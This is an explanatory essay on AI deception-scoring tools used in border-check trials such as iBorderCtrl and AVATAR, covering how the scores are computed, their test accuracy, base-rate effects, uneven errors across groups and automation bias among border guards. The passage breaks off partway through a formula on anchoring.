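# AI deception scores in border decisions: automation bias and who answers for errors

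## Deception scores and how a guard receives them

A deception score is a number or colour that software produces to show how likely a person is to be lying. The software measures signals from an interview, such as eye movements, small changes in the face or the sound of the voice, and compares them with recordings of people whom researchers asked to lie or tell the truth. Border and security agencies in Europe and the United States have tested tools of this kind since around 2010.

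In most of the designs, a human officer, the guard, receives the score and decides what happens to the traveller. Developers usually present this as the safeguard, since the software only advises. How much it protects anyone depends on how reliable the score is and how guards use it. Both also affect who should answer for the mistake when a truthful traveller comes under suspicion or a deceptive one gets through.

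The best-documented example is iBorderCtrl (Intelligent Portable Border Control System), a research project that ran from September 2016 to August 2019. According to *iBorderCtrl*, a profile by AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making, the European Union paid the full cost, about €4.5 million. The partners included Manchester Metropolitan University, several technology companies and the border police of Hungary, Latvia and Poland. They wanted to shorten queues at the EU's land borders by doing part of the check on non-EU nationals before they travelled.

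### The interview at home

The traveller begins at a computer, with no officer present. Under the plan Bilby (2017) described in *Avatar interviews and portable scanners to speed up border crossings*, the traveller uploads pictures of a passport, a visa and proof of funds, then spends a few minutes answering questions from an animated border officer while a webcam records.

The best guide to the questions is the laboratory version, which *Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing* (O'Shea, Crockett and colleagues, 2018) sets out in full. Its thirteen questions covered identity (family name, date and place of birth, citizenship) and the contents of a suitcase, and the last few asked for a friend or relative who could confirm who the traveller was. The developers started with real questions from Hungarian, Polish and Latvian border officers and from a Greek railway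 company, and substituted simpler ones where the originals made no sense in a laboratory.

In that experiment the officer on the screen was a still picture, and a researcher clicked from one question to the next. *Adapted Psychological Profiling Verses the Right to an Explainable Decision* (Crockett, 2018), a lecture by one of the developers, showed the avatar with neutral, sceptical and positive attitudes. In the finished system, the software was to choose among them according to the score on the previous answer. A traveller whose first answers scored badly would therefore have met a more sceptical interviewer for the rest of the conversation, well before any guard had seen a result.

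iBorderCtrl's Automatic Deception Detection System, built around an older Manchester program called Silent Talker, produces the deception score. It first finds the head and eyes in each frame of the video. Other components then register the state of each feature, such as whether the left eye is open, half closed or closed, and track how these states change over one second, or thirty frames. This produces 38 values for that second, covering the eyes, the face, head angle and a few other things. *The politics of deceptive borders* (Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik, 2019), a critical study of the project, gives increased redness of the face as one example.

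The 38 values go into a neural network, a program that adjusts its internal weights until its outputs fit a set of labelled examples. The examples came from 32 volunteers. Fifteen answered truthfully about themselves and a suitcase of holiday things. The other seventeen were given false identities and a prohibited item hidden in a perfume box, such as a packet of soap powder standing in for drugs. The network learned which combinations of values from their faces best separated the two groups; nobody wrote a rule that blinking or blushing counts as lying. In a lecture, Crockett called Silent Talker "a collection of black box technologies", which suggests that there are limits to how well anyone can later explain why a particular answer got its score.

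### From one second of video to a score

For every usable second of an answer the network gives a value between −1 (truthful) and +1 (deceptive). A second is usable only if the software has found the face and both eyes. The deception score for the question, which O’Shea and colleagues write as D, is the plain average over the n usable seconds:

D = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

The system flags something, or marks it as probably deceptive, when its score is above a threshold. The developers used two cut-offs for each question. An average of +0.05 or more counted as deceptive, and an average of −0.05 or less counted as truthful. An answer counted as unknown if its average fell between the two or if it had no usable seconds.

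If an answer lasts five seconds and the network returns 0.4, −0.1, 0.2, −0.3 and 0.1 (invented figures), the average is 0.06 and the answer counts as deceptive. If the last value were 0 instead of 0.1, the average would be 0.04 and the answer would count as unknown. The unknown band covers only a twentieth of the scale, so an average close to the middle can still fall outside it. Averages of 0.06 and 0.9 are both reported as "deceptive", so the label doesn't show how far the average is from the middle.

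O'Shea and colleagues set the cut-offs by hand, using the suitcase recordings, and intended to adjust them after the first runs of the pilot. Whoever sets a cut-off determines the mix of errors that will reach the guard and much of the guard's workload.

### What appears on the tablet

Before the question scores reach the border, a second program, the Risk-Based Assessment Tool, combines the outcome of the interview with document checks, biometric matching and any available database records. For travellers who consented, the project also built a connection to Twitter. George Boultadakis of European Dynamics, the company that coordinated iBorderCtrl, defended this design in Courthouse News' *EU Tests AI Lie Detection at Border Crossings*, arguing that the system was safe because it relied on correlated risks from several analyses and never on one. He has a point, since sound documents could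 in principle outweigh a poor interview score. But combining the results also makes it harder for a guard who sees only the total to know how much of it came from the analysis of the traveller's face.

After the interview, the traveller receives a QR code. At the crossing, the guard scans it with a portable device, which retrieves the traveller's file and, according to project documents that AlgorithmWatch obtained, a risk score. Anastasia Garbi, also of European Dynamics, told Bilby that low-risk travellers then scan their passports and get an automatic result that allows them to cross. High-risk travellers go through more advanced document scanning, fingerprinting, face matching and a palm-vein scan. The system then recalculates the overall risk, and "it is up to an agent to accept it or not", she said.

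In Garbi's version, the guard's judgement comes at the end of the high-risk route. The rest of that route is part of what border agencies call secondary inspection, the longer interview or search to which a guard can send a traveller after the first check. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik read the project's general scheme the same way, with a person whose answers look deceptive going on to an interview with a human guard. Minkin and Brandner (2024), in *Borderline decisions?*, also describe a system in which the guard makes the final decision after a security check, with the software's data as background.

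### A truthful traveller with a score of 48

The Intercept's *We Tested Europe’s New Lie Detector for Travelers* describes how a reporter went through the whole procedure in 2019, taking the test before she crossed from Serbia into Hungary. By The Intercept's account, she answered all sixteen questions honestly. The system classed four of her answers as false and gave her a score of 48 out of 100.

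The guard's tablet displayed a score out of 100 to show whether the system had classed the traveller as truthful. It is unclear how the reporter's score relates to the four answers out of sixteen, or 25 per cent, that the system labelled false. Neither The Intercept nor the developers' paper explains how question scores between −1 and +1 become a figure out of 100. The number of answers labelled false separately determined whether a traveller was rated medium or high risk. The system therefore applied at least two thresholds before the guard saw a result, one to turn each question's average score into a label and another to turn the count of labels into a risk category.

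Her case is a wrong flag, a truthful traveller whom the system marks as deceptive. A wrong clearance is the opposite error, a deceptive traveller whom the system marks as truthful. If the network had passed one of the laboratory volunteers with soap powder in the perfume box, that would have been a wrong clearance. Moving a threshold trades one error for the other. Had the project required an average of, say, +0.3 before calling an answer deceptive, fewer honest people would have had answers marked as false, and more of the volunteers with hidden packets would have got through. (In the laboratory the developers reported roughly 75 per cent accuracy on people new to the system.)

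A guard should also have a better chance of discovering a wrong flag than a wrong clearance. A wrong flag is supposed to lead to a further check, where a guard may notice that nothing is amiss. A wrongly cleared traveller crosses quickly, and nobody learns of the mistake unless something else reveals it.

The Hungarian policeman told the reporter that the system suggested further checks, but nobody carried them out. He may have chosen to override the score, but this is weak evidence that guards resist such scores, because the test was voluntary. The developers had also told Courthouse News that the system did not replace regular border checks and was not an authorised law enforcement tool, so the officer may have had no authority to act on the result. The reporter learned what the file contained only after filing a data access request, because the project did not usually disclose results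 to travellers.

There is also a dispute over whether the episode should have been possible. In its answer to a *Parliamentary question*, the European Commission (2020) passed on the project's report that the trials had involved only the project's own staff, and added that iBorderCtrl had never envisaged piloting a working system. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that a journalist has a copy of her own result, or with the project's final report, *Intelligent Portable Border Control System*. That report, published by the Commission's own research information service, CORDIS, describes extensive pilot tests in three countries and two phases, with border guards taking part. The staff-only description may fit some of the tests, but it does not fit all of them.

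### The AVATAR kiosk

The American counterpart, AVATAR (Automated Virtual Agent for Truth Assessments in Real-Time), is older and conducts the interview at the checkpoint. It is a kiosk with an animated interviewer and sensors that record the face, voice, eyes and body. It came out of research at the University of Arizona, which Frontex, the EU's border agency, had also been funding since 2009, according to *EU project iBorderCtrl* (2021). Researchers tested the kiosk on the southern US border, and in 2012 the same team ran field experiments with border guards from several EU countries. A company, Discern Science International, later set out to sell it.

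AVATAR reports a colour. According to Verdict, a technology news site, green means the system has found no problem, yellow means something is of concern, and red means there are serious issues. Yellow and red are both flags that send the traveller to a human for closer investigation. A colour is harder to misread than an unexplained score of 48, but it gives the guard less information, because a traveller barely over the threshold for red looks the same as one far beyond it.

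Igor Baikalov, chief scientist at the security firm Securonix, told the site that false positives did not worry him much, because the kiosk does not replace human guards and lets them concentrate on suspicious people. His argument applies to travellers who get yellow or red, but a smuggler who gets green never reaches the guard whose judgement is supposed to make the system safe.

### Trials, plans and use up to late 2026

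No border agency is publicly known to use deception scores in routine checks. The public record shows only trials, and plans that went further than those trials. Agencies do not always publish what they test, so a lack of reports is weaker evidence that the scores are not used than it would be for passport gates.

In 2011, the UK Border Agency tried a tool at the immigration desk that combined facial and thermal images. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik note that little is known about the results of that pilot or the AVATAR tests. CPO Magazine reported that the iBorderCtrl pilots covered travellers on trains, in vehicles and on foot, while the consortium's website stated that the system could not be used for actual border checks. More than five years after the iBorderCtrl pilots ended, AlgorithmWatch still could not obtain the documents describing their results. *Automated decision-making and artificial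 intelligence at European borders*, a legal study from 2024, still treats both iBorderCtrl and AVATAR as pilots.

The plans went beyond the pure research that the Commission described. One project document states the aim to "one day move beyond research outcomes and onto real products on the market". Another, whose redacted text the European Parliament member Patrick Breyer managed to read, proposed approaching politicians and officials because the technology might need legal reforms before anyone could use it. *EU project iBorderCtrl* reports that European Dynamics presented the results to Frontex in Warsaw. A successor project, TRESSPASS, received about €8 million from the Commission. AlgorithmWatch's *TRESSPASS* describes its interview tool as picking out smiling, blinking, leaning and hand movements from video. Asked on its website whether it was examining lie detectors, the project answered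 "Yes, in the general sense". TRESSPASS was also a research project, and its funding does not show that any crossing point adopted the tool.

The Pentagon's work on deception scores mainly concerns people with access to secrets and has little to do with travellers. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which vets holders of security clearances, has evaluated EyeDetect, a commercial product that computes a "credibility score" from a person's pupil size and eye movements as they answer questions on a screen. Biometric Update's *Eye-movement deception detection studied as part of Pentagon’s vetting modernization* traces the programme through budget papers. After tests at the Defense Intelligence Agency gave mixed results, the programme commissioned its own algorithm from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. A later field evaluation was to use issues relevant to the Texas-Mexico border.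 Insiders told Biometric Update that this was meant to test the method on a different population, and the budget papers it cites do not describe a border deployment. The site also found no directive allowing such scores as evidence in clearance decisions.

The department has also been trying to modernise the polygraph, which records pulse, blood pressure and breathing while an examiner asks questions. According to Potomac Officers Club, the Defense Innovation Unit chose Presage and Altec to build prototypes, one of them using ordinary consumer cameras. Executive Gov reported that an earlier call for such tools had mentioned natural language processing, software that analyses wording. In July 2025 Defense One cited an assessment that AI lie detection was nowhere near ready for operational use.

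A year later the department still seemed to be pursuing it. Presentation slides and earlier official statements indicated that, as of July 2026, it was preparing AI tools to estimate trustworthiness from text, voices and faces. Defense News put critics' objections to the agency, which replied that the polygraph effort's current research does not include generative AI, large language models, facial coding, micro-expression analysis or vocal analysis (Sternstein, 2026, *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?*, published 5 October). The department also said it would keep monitoring such technologies for possible use later, so the reply does not rule them out for the future. The agency did not address other kinds of AI models listed on the slides, which scan spoken and written language for "deceptive speech", so it is unclear whether that work continues.

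## What a deception score can and cannot tell a guard

A guard who takes a high score to mean that the traveller is probably lying is making several assumptions. Lying must put people into a state of mind that honest travellers don't share. That state must change their face, voice or choice of words in a way that a camera or microphone picks up. The software must then recognise the pattern in someone it has never recorded before, and the lie must be about something that matters at a border. If any of these assumptions is weak, the score carries little information.

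### From lying to a visible or audible sign

O'Shea and colleagues expect liars to feel stress, carry a heavier mental load, control their behaviour and sometimes enjoy the deceit. Lin, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *SVC 2025*, summarise some evidence for this from a 2003 review, which found that liars tended to give fewer details, sound tenser and press their lips together more often. Some of these signs were stronger when liars had more reason to succeed, as people lying at a border presumably do.

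Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik point out that people telling the truth also work at appearing honest when an interview has consequences. Liars can rehearse, which reduces the mental effort of lying. A 2003 review of 158 cues to deception found most of them unreliable. The book chapter *Unobtrusive deception detection* reports that no behaviour or bodily signal indicates lying in all situations. The cues that do exist are average differences between groups of people, and even a real difference can be of very little use in judging the person at the desk.

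The best-known theory about the face comes from the psychologist Paul Ekman, who studied recordings of proven liars frame by frame and concluded that people cannot consciously control every facial muscle while they feel an emotion, so very brief "micro-expressions" appear. Minkin and Brandner found that other psychologists read these as signs of suppressed emotion, whatever its cause, so a traveller hiding his irritation at the queue would show them too. The US airport security agency trained officers to look for micro-expressions among 94 criteria, in a programme that cost $900 million between 2007 and 2013. The Skeptic's *Digital deception detection doesn't work* notes that the agency had not first validated the method scientifically.

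iBorderCtrl's developers were themselves unconvinced by micro-expressions and wrote that the studies gave no persuasive evidence for using them at borders. Silent Talker tracks smaller movements instead and needs no theory of why they occur. This sidesteps the quarrel over Ekman, but it also leaves the program with nothing to recommend it except its test results.

Voice has the worst record of the three. Voice stress analysis looks for tiny tremors in speech, and O'Shea and colleagues concluded that it does no better than chance. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik cite an experiment in which one such product identified only 15 per cent of the deceptive people. They also note that a British welfare department gave up on another after spending £2.4 million. Wording does better. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026) report in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* that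 single cues in what people say or write give about 55 to 60 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 for guessing, and that combinations of cues can in theory reach about 68.

Even a genuine sign of deception is useless if the equipment misses it. The shortest micro-expressions last about a twenty-fifth of a second, and researchers usually film them at 200 frames per second. iBorderCtrl recorded at 30, so the shortest would fill roughly one frame. General-purpose AI models that accept video often process far fewer frames. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2025) reports that one such model described a courtroom witness as making minimal hand gestures when human annotators had recorded complex ones.

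Accuracy tests never check whether lying predicts risk. iBorderCtrl treated deception as a predictor of guilt, and Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik found nothing in its public documents to support that assumption. A traveller may lie about visiting a lover, while a courier who doesn't know what is in her bag can answer every question truthfully.

Minkin and Brandner fairly argue in defence of these tools that a disputed theory would not matter much if the software could reliably distinguish lies from truths, since people can use a tool before experts agree on why it works. The case for these tools therefore depends entirely on how accurate they prove in tests.

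### The published iBorderCtrl test

The liars among the 32 volunteers in the suitcase experiment were acting. The developers varied how serious the pretence felt, from hidden seeds to a test tube of supposedly infectious material, accompanied by a video about its use as a weapon. But none of the volunteers risked being refused entry to a country.

O'Shea and colleagues tested the network in two ways, with very different results. In the first test, they trained it on most of the one-second video samples and tested it on the rest. The best network correctly classified about 97 per cent of the truthful samples and about 97 per cent of the deceptive ones. But the test samples came from people whose other samples were in the training set, so the network had already been trained on their faces. The 448 video files also yielded 86,586 samples, or about 193 per file. Answers to questions such as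 "What is your family name?" are short, so the one-second windows must have overlapped heavily, and many test samples were probably near copies of training samples.

For the second test, the researchers held back one truthful and one deceptive participant, trained the network on the other thirty and tested it on that pair. They did this nine times. Average accuracy fell to 75.55 per cent for the truthful participants and 73.66 per cent for the deceptive ones. These are the relevant figures for a border, where everybody is new to the system.

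The figure is uncertain, though. Results for individual participants ranged from 38 to 100 per cent among the truthful and from 10 to 100 per cent among the deceptive. With nine people in each group, a rough 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 57 to 94 per cent for truthful people and from 47 to 100 per cent for liars, so the network may have been guessing about the liars. The researchers also set the cut-offs by hand from the same recordings, which tends to inflate results. They described the work as a first stage and asked for more data.

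The percentages also measure how much of one person's interview the network classified correctly, not the share of people it would have classified correctly overall. If the network misclassified about a quarter of separate answers, an honest traveller who answered sixteen questions would have about four marked as false. This happened to The Intercept's reporter, so her result looks more like the system's usual laboratory performance than a malfunction.

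### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later work on video has used larger collections of recordings and much more powerful models. The most useful results for a border come from two open competitions, because the organisers tested entries on material unlike the training material. Lin and colleagues report that the best of 21 teams reached 62.4 per cent in 2025. *SVC 2026* (Zhu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner reached 71.35 per cent a year later. The winning team turned measurements of facial movement into written descriptions and had a language model interpret them.

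The improvement is real, but only one team achieved it. The next two scored about 57 per cent and did worse than that accuracy suggests. The organisers also report F1, a measure that is high only if a tool catches most lies without flagging many truths. The second team's F1 was 7.69 out of 100. Given its accuracy and the organisers' definition of F1, the lies it caught made up less than 2 per cent of all the clips, and it had called almost everybody truthful.

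*DecepGPT* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports how one model's accuracy changed with the setting. When trained and tested on the same kind of recording, the model was right 73 per cent of the time on clips from a comedy game show, and 63 and 61 per cent on two laboratory collections. When tested on a collection it had not trained on, it averaged 60 per cent. The researchers also assembled clips from the American, German, Vietnamese and Bulgarian versions of a television show in which one truthful contestant and two impostors claim the same identity. Accuracy averaged 62.6 per cent within a country and 57.7 per cent across countries. Two thirds of those contestants were lying, so a rule that called everyone a liar would have scored 67 per cent. That rule cannot distinguish liars from truthful people, and the model may well do better at this, but an accuracy figure means little without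 the share of people tested who were lying.

Reported results are higher for courtroom video. *Deception Detection in Videos* (Wu et al., 2018) reports an AUC of 0.877 on people outside the training set, meaning that a randomly chosen lie got a higher score than a randomly chosen truth about 88 per cent of the time. Miah and colleagues got 83.5 per cent accuracy from a fairly simple network on a set of 121 trial clips. These are at least real statements with real stakes, but the labels in that set come from the outcome of the trial, with a guilty verdict counting as deception. A network that picks up whatever made a defendant look guilty to a jury would therefore score well without detecting any lies.

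The fullest evidence on detecting lies from wording is the review by Loconte and colleagues, which covers 25 years of research and pools 3,653 models. Average accuracy was 74.4 per cent where half the statements were lies. Large language models, which researchers mostly just prompted, were about one percentage point less accurate than older statistical methods, while smaller language models trained for the task were a few points more accurate. Accuracy was nearly five points lower on average when models were tested on a separate dataset, and some models fell to chance when the subject changed, for instance from false opinions to false intentions. Only 24 per cent of the models had been tested on a separate dataset.

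The average also comes largely from material unlike a border interview. About 41 per cent of the reports used fake reviews, and 82 per cent used English. After adjustment for other differences between studies, the review's accuracy estimate is 62 per cent for in-person experiments and about 80 per cent for online ones. The lower figure is uncertain because in-person experiments are fewer and smaller, but they are closer to a border interview.

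Miah and colleagues found the same unevenness within one model. Working from transcripts, GPT-4o was right about 80 per cent of the time on the trial clips but 56 per cent on laboratory recordings of people describing someone they liked or disliked. (Some of the trials were famous, so the model's training data may have included their outcomes.) The models' explanations are perhaps more worrying than their scores. Meta's Llama 3.1 cited vagueness when it called sixteen of the laboratory statements deceptive, but eleven of those were true. Models also treated hesitation and filler words as signs of lying, which could count against anyone who is tired or speaking a second language.

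Language models have improved a great deal since GPT-4o, and newer ones may well do better, but a stronger model cannot fix unreliable labels of which statements are true. Only about one report in eight in Loconte and colleagues' review used statements whose truth the researchers could fully check. Loconte and colleagues still view software more favourably than one might expect from these numbers, because people judging without help are right around 54 per cent of the time, little better than chance. Minkin and Brandner cite a contrasting study in which trained parole officers reached 76.7 per cent, but that is a single study, and the larger reviews find professionals about as poor at detecting lies as everyone else.

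### What a flag means when few people lie

Even if a tool really does get 75 per cent of cases right at the border, the chance that a flagged traveller is lying is usually far below 75 per cent.

A tool's sensitivity is the share of liars it flags, and its specificity is the share of truthful people it clears. Neither rate depends on how many liars there are. A guard wants to know the chance that a flagged traveller is lying, which depends on both rates and on the base rate, the share of all screened travellers who are lying about something that matters.

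If 100 of 10,000 travellers are lying, a tool with a sensitivity and a specificity of 75 per cent flags 75 of the liars. It also flags a quarter of the 9,900 truthful travellers, or 2,475 people. Only 75 of the 2,550 flagged travellers are lying, so a flag raises the chance that a traveller is lying from 1 per cent to about 3 per cent. The tool clears the other 7,450 travellers, including 25 liars, so a clearance lowers the chance from 1 per cent to about a third of 1 per cent.

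The likelihood ratio gives the same answer with less arithmetic. For a flag, it is the share of liars flagged divided by the share of truthful people flagged:

likelihood ratio = sensitivity / (1 − specificity) = 0.75 / 0.25 = 3

Multiplying the odds that a traveller is lying by this ratio gives the odds after a flag. If one traveller in 100 is lying, the odds rise from 1 to 99 to 3 to 99, so a flagged traveller has about a 3 per cent chance of lying. When the system clears a traveller, the ratio is (1 − sensitivity) / specificity, here one third. A result with a ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged.

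The next table repeats the calculation for a better tool and for a border where one traveller in ten is lying.

| Base rate | Right on each group | People flagged | Liars among them | Chance of a lie after a flag | Liars cleared | Chance of a lie after a clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 75% | 2,550 | 75 | 2.9% | 25 | 0.3% |
| 1% | 90% | 1,080 | 90 | 8.3% | 10 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 75% | 3,000 | 750 | 25% | 250 | 3.6% |
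| 10% | 90% | 1,800 | 900 | 50% | 100 | 1.2% |

At a border where 1 per cent of travellers lie, eleven out of twelve flags would still fall on truthful people even if the tool were 90 per cent accurate, which is well above any result in the tests on unfamiliar settings. For half the flags to be correct, the tool would have to be right 99 per cent of the time about both liars and truthful people.

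Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik used iBorderCtrl's own laboratory figures to calculate how often a flag would be correct. If 5 per cent of travellers were lying, 13.7 per cent of flags would be correct. If one in a thousand were lying, only 0.3 per cent would be. About a quarter of all travellers would have to be lying before a flag was as likely to be right as wrong. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik could not find out what proportion of liars the project had assumed. Even a correct flag may be of no use to the guard, because the traveller may be lying about something harmless, such as a holiday romance.

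The score could still help an agency that has to choose whom to inspect and has no better way of choosing. If guards picked 2,550 of the 10,000 travellers at random, they would expect to find 25 or 26 liars. The 2,550 travellers the tool selects include 75 liars, about three times as many. This gain depends on the tool remaining 75 per cent accurate at the border, and guards would also inspect 2,475 truthful people.

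### Moving the threshold

Moving the threshold raises either sensitivity or specificity and lowers the other. To see by how much, suppose the scores of truthful travellers and liars form overlapping bell curves of the same width, with the liars' curve centred a little higher on the scale. If a threshold midway between the two peaks classifies 75 per cent of each group correctly, the curves determine the accuracy for each group at any other threshold.

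Raising the threshold until only 5 per cent of truthful travellers score above it cuts wrong flags from 2,475 to 495, but the tool then catches only about 38 of the 100 liars. Lowering it until 95 of the liars score above it also flags about 6,100 truthful travellers. The chance that a flag is correct is about 7 per cent at the higher threshold and 1.5 per cent at the lower one. No threshold eliminates both kinds of error, and only better software, which would move the curves apart, could do that.

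The choice of threshold therefore depends on how bad each error is, which the software cannot determine. Someone has to weigh a long queue of wrongly suspected families against one missed smuggler, and a guard who doesn't know the threshold cannot know how that person weighed them.

On these curves, a truthful traveller is as likely as a liar to score exactly at the midway threshold, so that score has a likelihood ratio of 1. The ratio of 3 for a flag is an average over everybody above the threshold. A score far above it might have a ratio near 10, while a score just above it gives the guard almost no reason for suspicion. A guard who sees only a label or a red light cannot tell which kind of score triggered it.

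### Why errors may fall unevenly

A tool with an overall accuracy of 75 per cent can work well on some travellers and badly on others. One likely cause is the training data. Of the 32 people in the suitcase experiment, 22 were men and 22 were white Europeans, although the system was meant for people from outside the EU. Hall and Clapton (2021), in *Programming the machine*, argue that software built on such a sample is likely to be less accurate for everybody else, and they worry especially about LGBT travellers, people of colour and asylum seekers.

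How the roles were divided between women and men may have mattered more than the totals. Seven of the ten women played liars, compared with ten of the 22 men. According to Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik, gender was one of the network's 38 input values, so the network could have improved its training results just by scoring women as more deceptive. The test on unseen people included one truthful woman. The network classified 38 per cent of her interview correctly, the lowest result among the nine truthful participants, but it classified 100 per cent correctly for four of the five deceptive women. One woman's result can't establish a bias, but such a bias would produce this pattern. O'Shea and colleagues acknowledged that the imbalance might have influenced the network.

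A balanced sample would not remove the problem if the signs of lying differ between groups. *Linguistic cues to deception and perceived deception in interview dialogues* (2018) found that the wording of lies varied with gender and native language, and Loconte and colleagues cite work in which some verbal cues found in one language did not hold in another. Cameras may also introduce errors. Zhu and colleagues list lighting and skin tone among the factors that interfere with software for reading the pulse from slight changes in facial colour, and the same factors could affect a deception tool that uses redness of the face.

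If specificity fell to 60 per cent for one group while sensitivity stayed at 75, the tool would flag 40 per cent of that group's truthful members instead of 25. A flag would also be weaker evidence of deception for that group, raising the chance that the person is lying from 1 per cent to only 1.9. The size of such differences in practice is unknown because the results of the border pilots, which might have shown them, remain undisclosed.

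### Giving the score its due weight

A guard is justified in relying on a deception score when it changes their estimate of the chance that a traveller is lying by exactly as much as the score's likelihood ratio for similar travellers warrants. A guard can fail this standard by ignoring a useful score or by obeying a weak one.

At a crossing where 1 per cent of travellers lie, a person flagged by the 75 per cent tool is 97 per cent likely to be truthful. A flag could justify another question or a second look at a document, if the burden on the traveller is small, but not an accusation or a refusal of entry. A clearance would not be a reason to stop paying attention, since it lowers the chance that the traveller is lying by less than one percentage point.

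The same flag deserves more weight when the guard already has other evidence of a lie. Suppose an inconsistency in the travel documents has led the guard to put the chance of a lie at 20 per cent. A flag would raise it to 43 per cent, and a clearance would lower it to about 8 per cent. These figures hold only if the two pieces of evidence are independent. A guard who became suspicious because the traveller looked nervous learns very little from a high score that reflects the same nervousness, and should not count that nervousness twice.

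The ratio also has to fit the setting. At 60 per cent accuracy, roughly that of Huang and colleagues' model on unfamiliar recordings, the ratio drops from 3 to 1.5, and a flag raises the estimate from 1 per cent to 1.5. To use a score properly, the guard would need error rates from real crossings, for comparable travellers and at the threshold in force, and some idea of the base rate. The Hungarian policeman who saw a 48 on his tablet had none of this information. He could not tell whether the ratio was 3, 1.5 or 1, so he had no good reason to treat the reporter differently from anyone else in the queue.

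## Automation bias and how it differs from sensible reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than its reliability and the other evidence justify. If one traveller in 100 at a crossing is lying, and the system flags liars at three times the rate of truthful travellers (a likelihood ratio of 3), a flagged traveller has about a 3 per cent chance of lying. A guard who reacts as if the ratio were 30 will put that chance at about 23 per cent, which makes a long search look much more reasonable than it is.

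A guard can also give the score too much weight without overestimating its reliability, simply by ignoring other evidence, such as the passport, the ticket and the traveller's own account. In *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, a guide for public bodies, Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024) make this neglect central to their definition of automation bias, in which an operator defers to a system so much that they overlook or ignore evidence that it is failing. The EU's AI Act also names the bias, but Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) point out in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that there is no settled way to test whether the people overseeing a system recognise the bias in themselves.

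### Two errors at the passport booth

Researchers divide the mistakes caused by automation bias into two kinds. A commission error is acting on a wrong output, and an omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it.

Suppose a nurse travelling for a week's holiday gets a red result on the AI deception test. Her visa is valid, her return ticket fits her story, and the hotel confirms her booking when the border guard rings. If he still refuses her entry because of the red result, he commits a commission error. He would also commit one if he refused her because of the result without ringing the hotel.

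A man might tell the avatar that he has never overstayed a visa, and the system might show green even though the stamps in his passport prove that he has. If a guard who normally reads the stamps skips them because of the green light and lets him through, the guard has made an omission error.

An omission error requires a person who could have noticed the problem. If iBorderCtrl had rated a liar low-risk and let him cross automatically, the clearance would have been wrong, but no guard would have shown automation bias, because the designers had decided that nobody would check low-risk travellers.

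### The flight simulator experiments

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the best-known experiment on both errors. Eighty students flew eight short flights on a simple simulator. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watch a set of gauges, and press a button whenever they passed certain points on a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response.

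According to Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, the researchers told the aided students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map were always accurate. Anyone who checked them would have known the right response. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

The students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed an average of 0.18. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the instruments contradicted every one. Only one student followed none of them, and almost a quarter followed all six.

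Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) took the results as a reason for alarm about modern cockpits. But the aided students did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84 for the unaided students. People can rely too much on a machine and still do better with it than without it. The aid was right on 88 of the 100 events, so the students did about as well as if they had copied it. They could have got nearly everything right if they had combined it with instruments that were never wrong.

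Checking a machine's judgment is harder at a border than it was in the simulator experiment. Border officers have no instrument that shows for certain whether somebody is lying, and documents and databases expose only some lies. In the experiment, people skipped a check even though it was quick and decisive. People may well skip a slow and inconclusive check more often, but the experiment didn't test that.

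Later research suggests that the problem isn't confined to students. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the existing experiments and concluded that imperfect decision aids lead to both kinds of error, among experts as well as beginners and in teams as well as individuals. They linked automation bias to complacency, which is poor monitoring of an automated process, and argued that attention is central to both.

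### Why people rely too much on a machine

Reduced checking is the explanation with the most direct experimental support. Students who followed a wrong instruction in the simulator might have seen the gauges and discounted them, or never looked at them. To find out which, Skitka gave seventy other students a written scenario in which a cockpit computer indicated that engine 1 was on fire while the gauges indicated that engine 2 was failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in eighteen versions of the scenario, each stating how reliable the computer and the gauges were.

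With both sources in plain view, the students showed no general preference for the computer. On a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer), the average was 0.01. Most followed whichever source was more reliable. A similar scenario about a car gave an average of −0.01. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had probably acted without looking at the other instruments. In the aircraft scenario, though, some students leaned towards the computer and others towards the gauges. They were also answering on paper, with no aircraft to fly. But they could compare the stated reliability of two sources, while the Hungarian policeman had only a score of 48 on his tablet and could not make that comparison.

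The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work.

Workload is a related explanation. Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. At a border booth, those tasks might include managing a queue, scanning passports and dealing with a restless family. The evidence on time pressure is less clear. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in twenty images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate beside each image. Half of the images had a time limit. In about 7 per cent of the assisted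 judgements, an expert who had been on the correct side of a clinical cut-off moved to the wrong side, in line with a wrong AI estimate.

The time limit did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. Other experiments have found that people rely less on automation when time is short. The 7 per cent figure is a share of all assisted judgements, including those where the AI was right, so the rate among cases where the AI could have misled an expert must be higher. But some of the experts might have changed their answers after two weeks even without the AI.

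A third explanation is anchoring, which means giving too much weight to the first piece of information one receives. Researchers often measure the pull of advice as a weight:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

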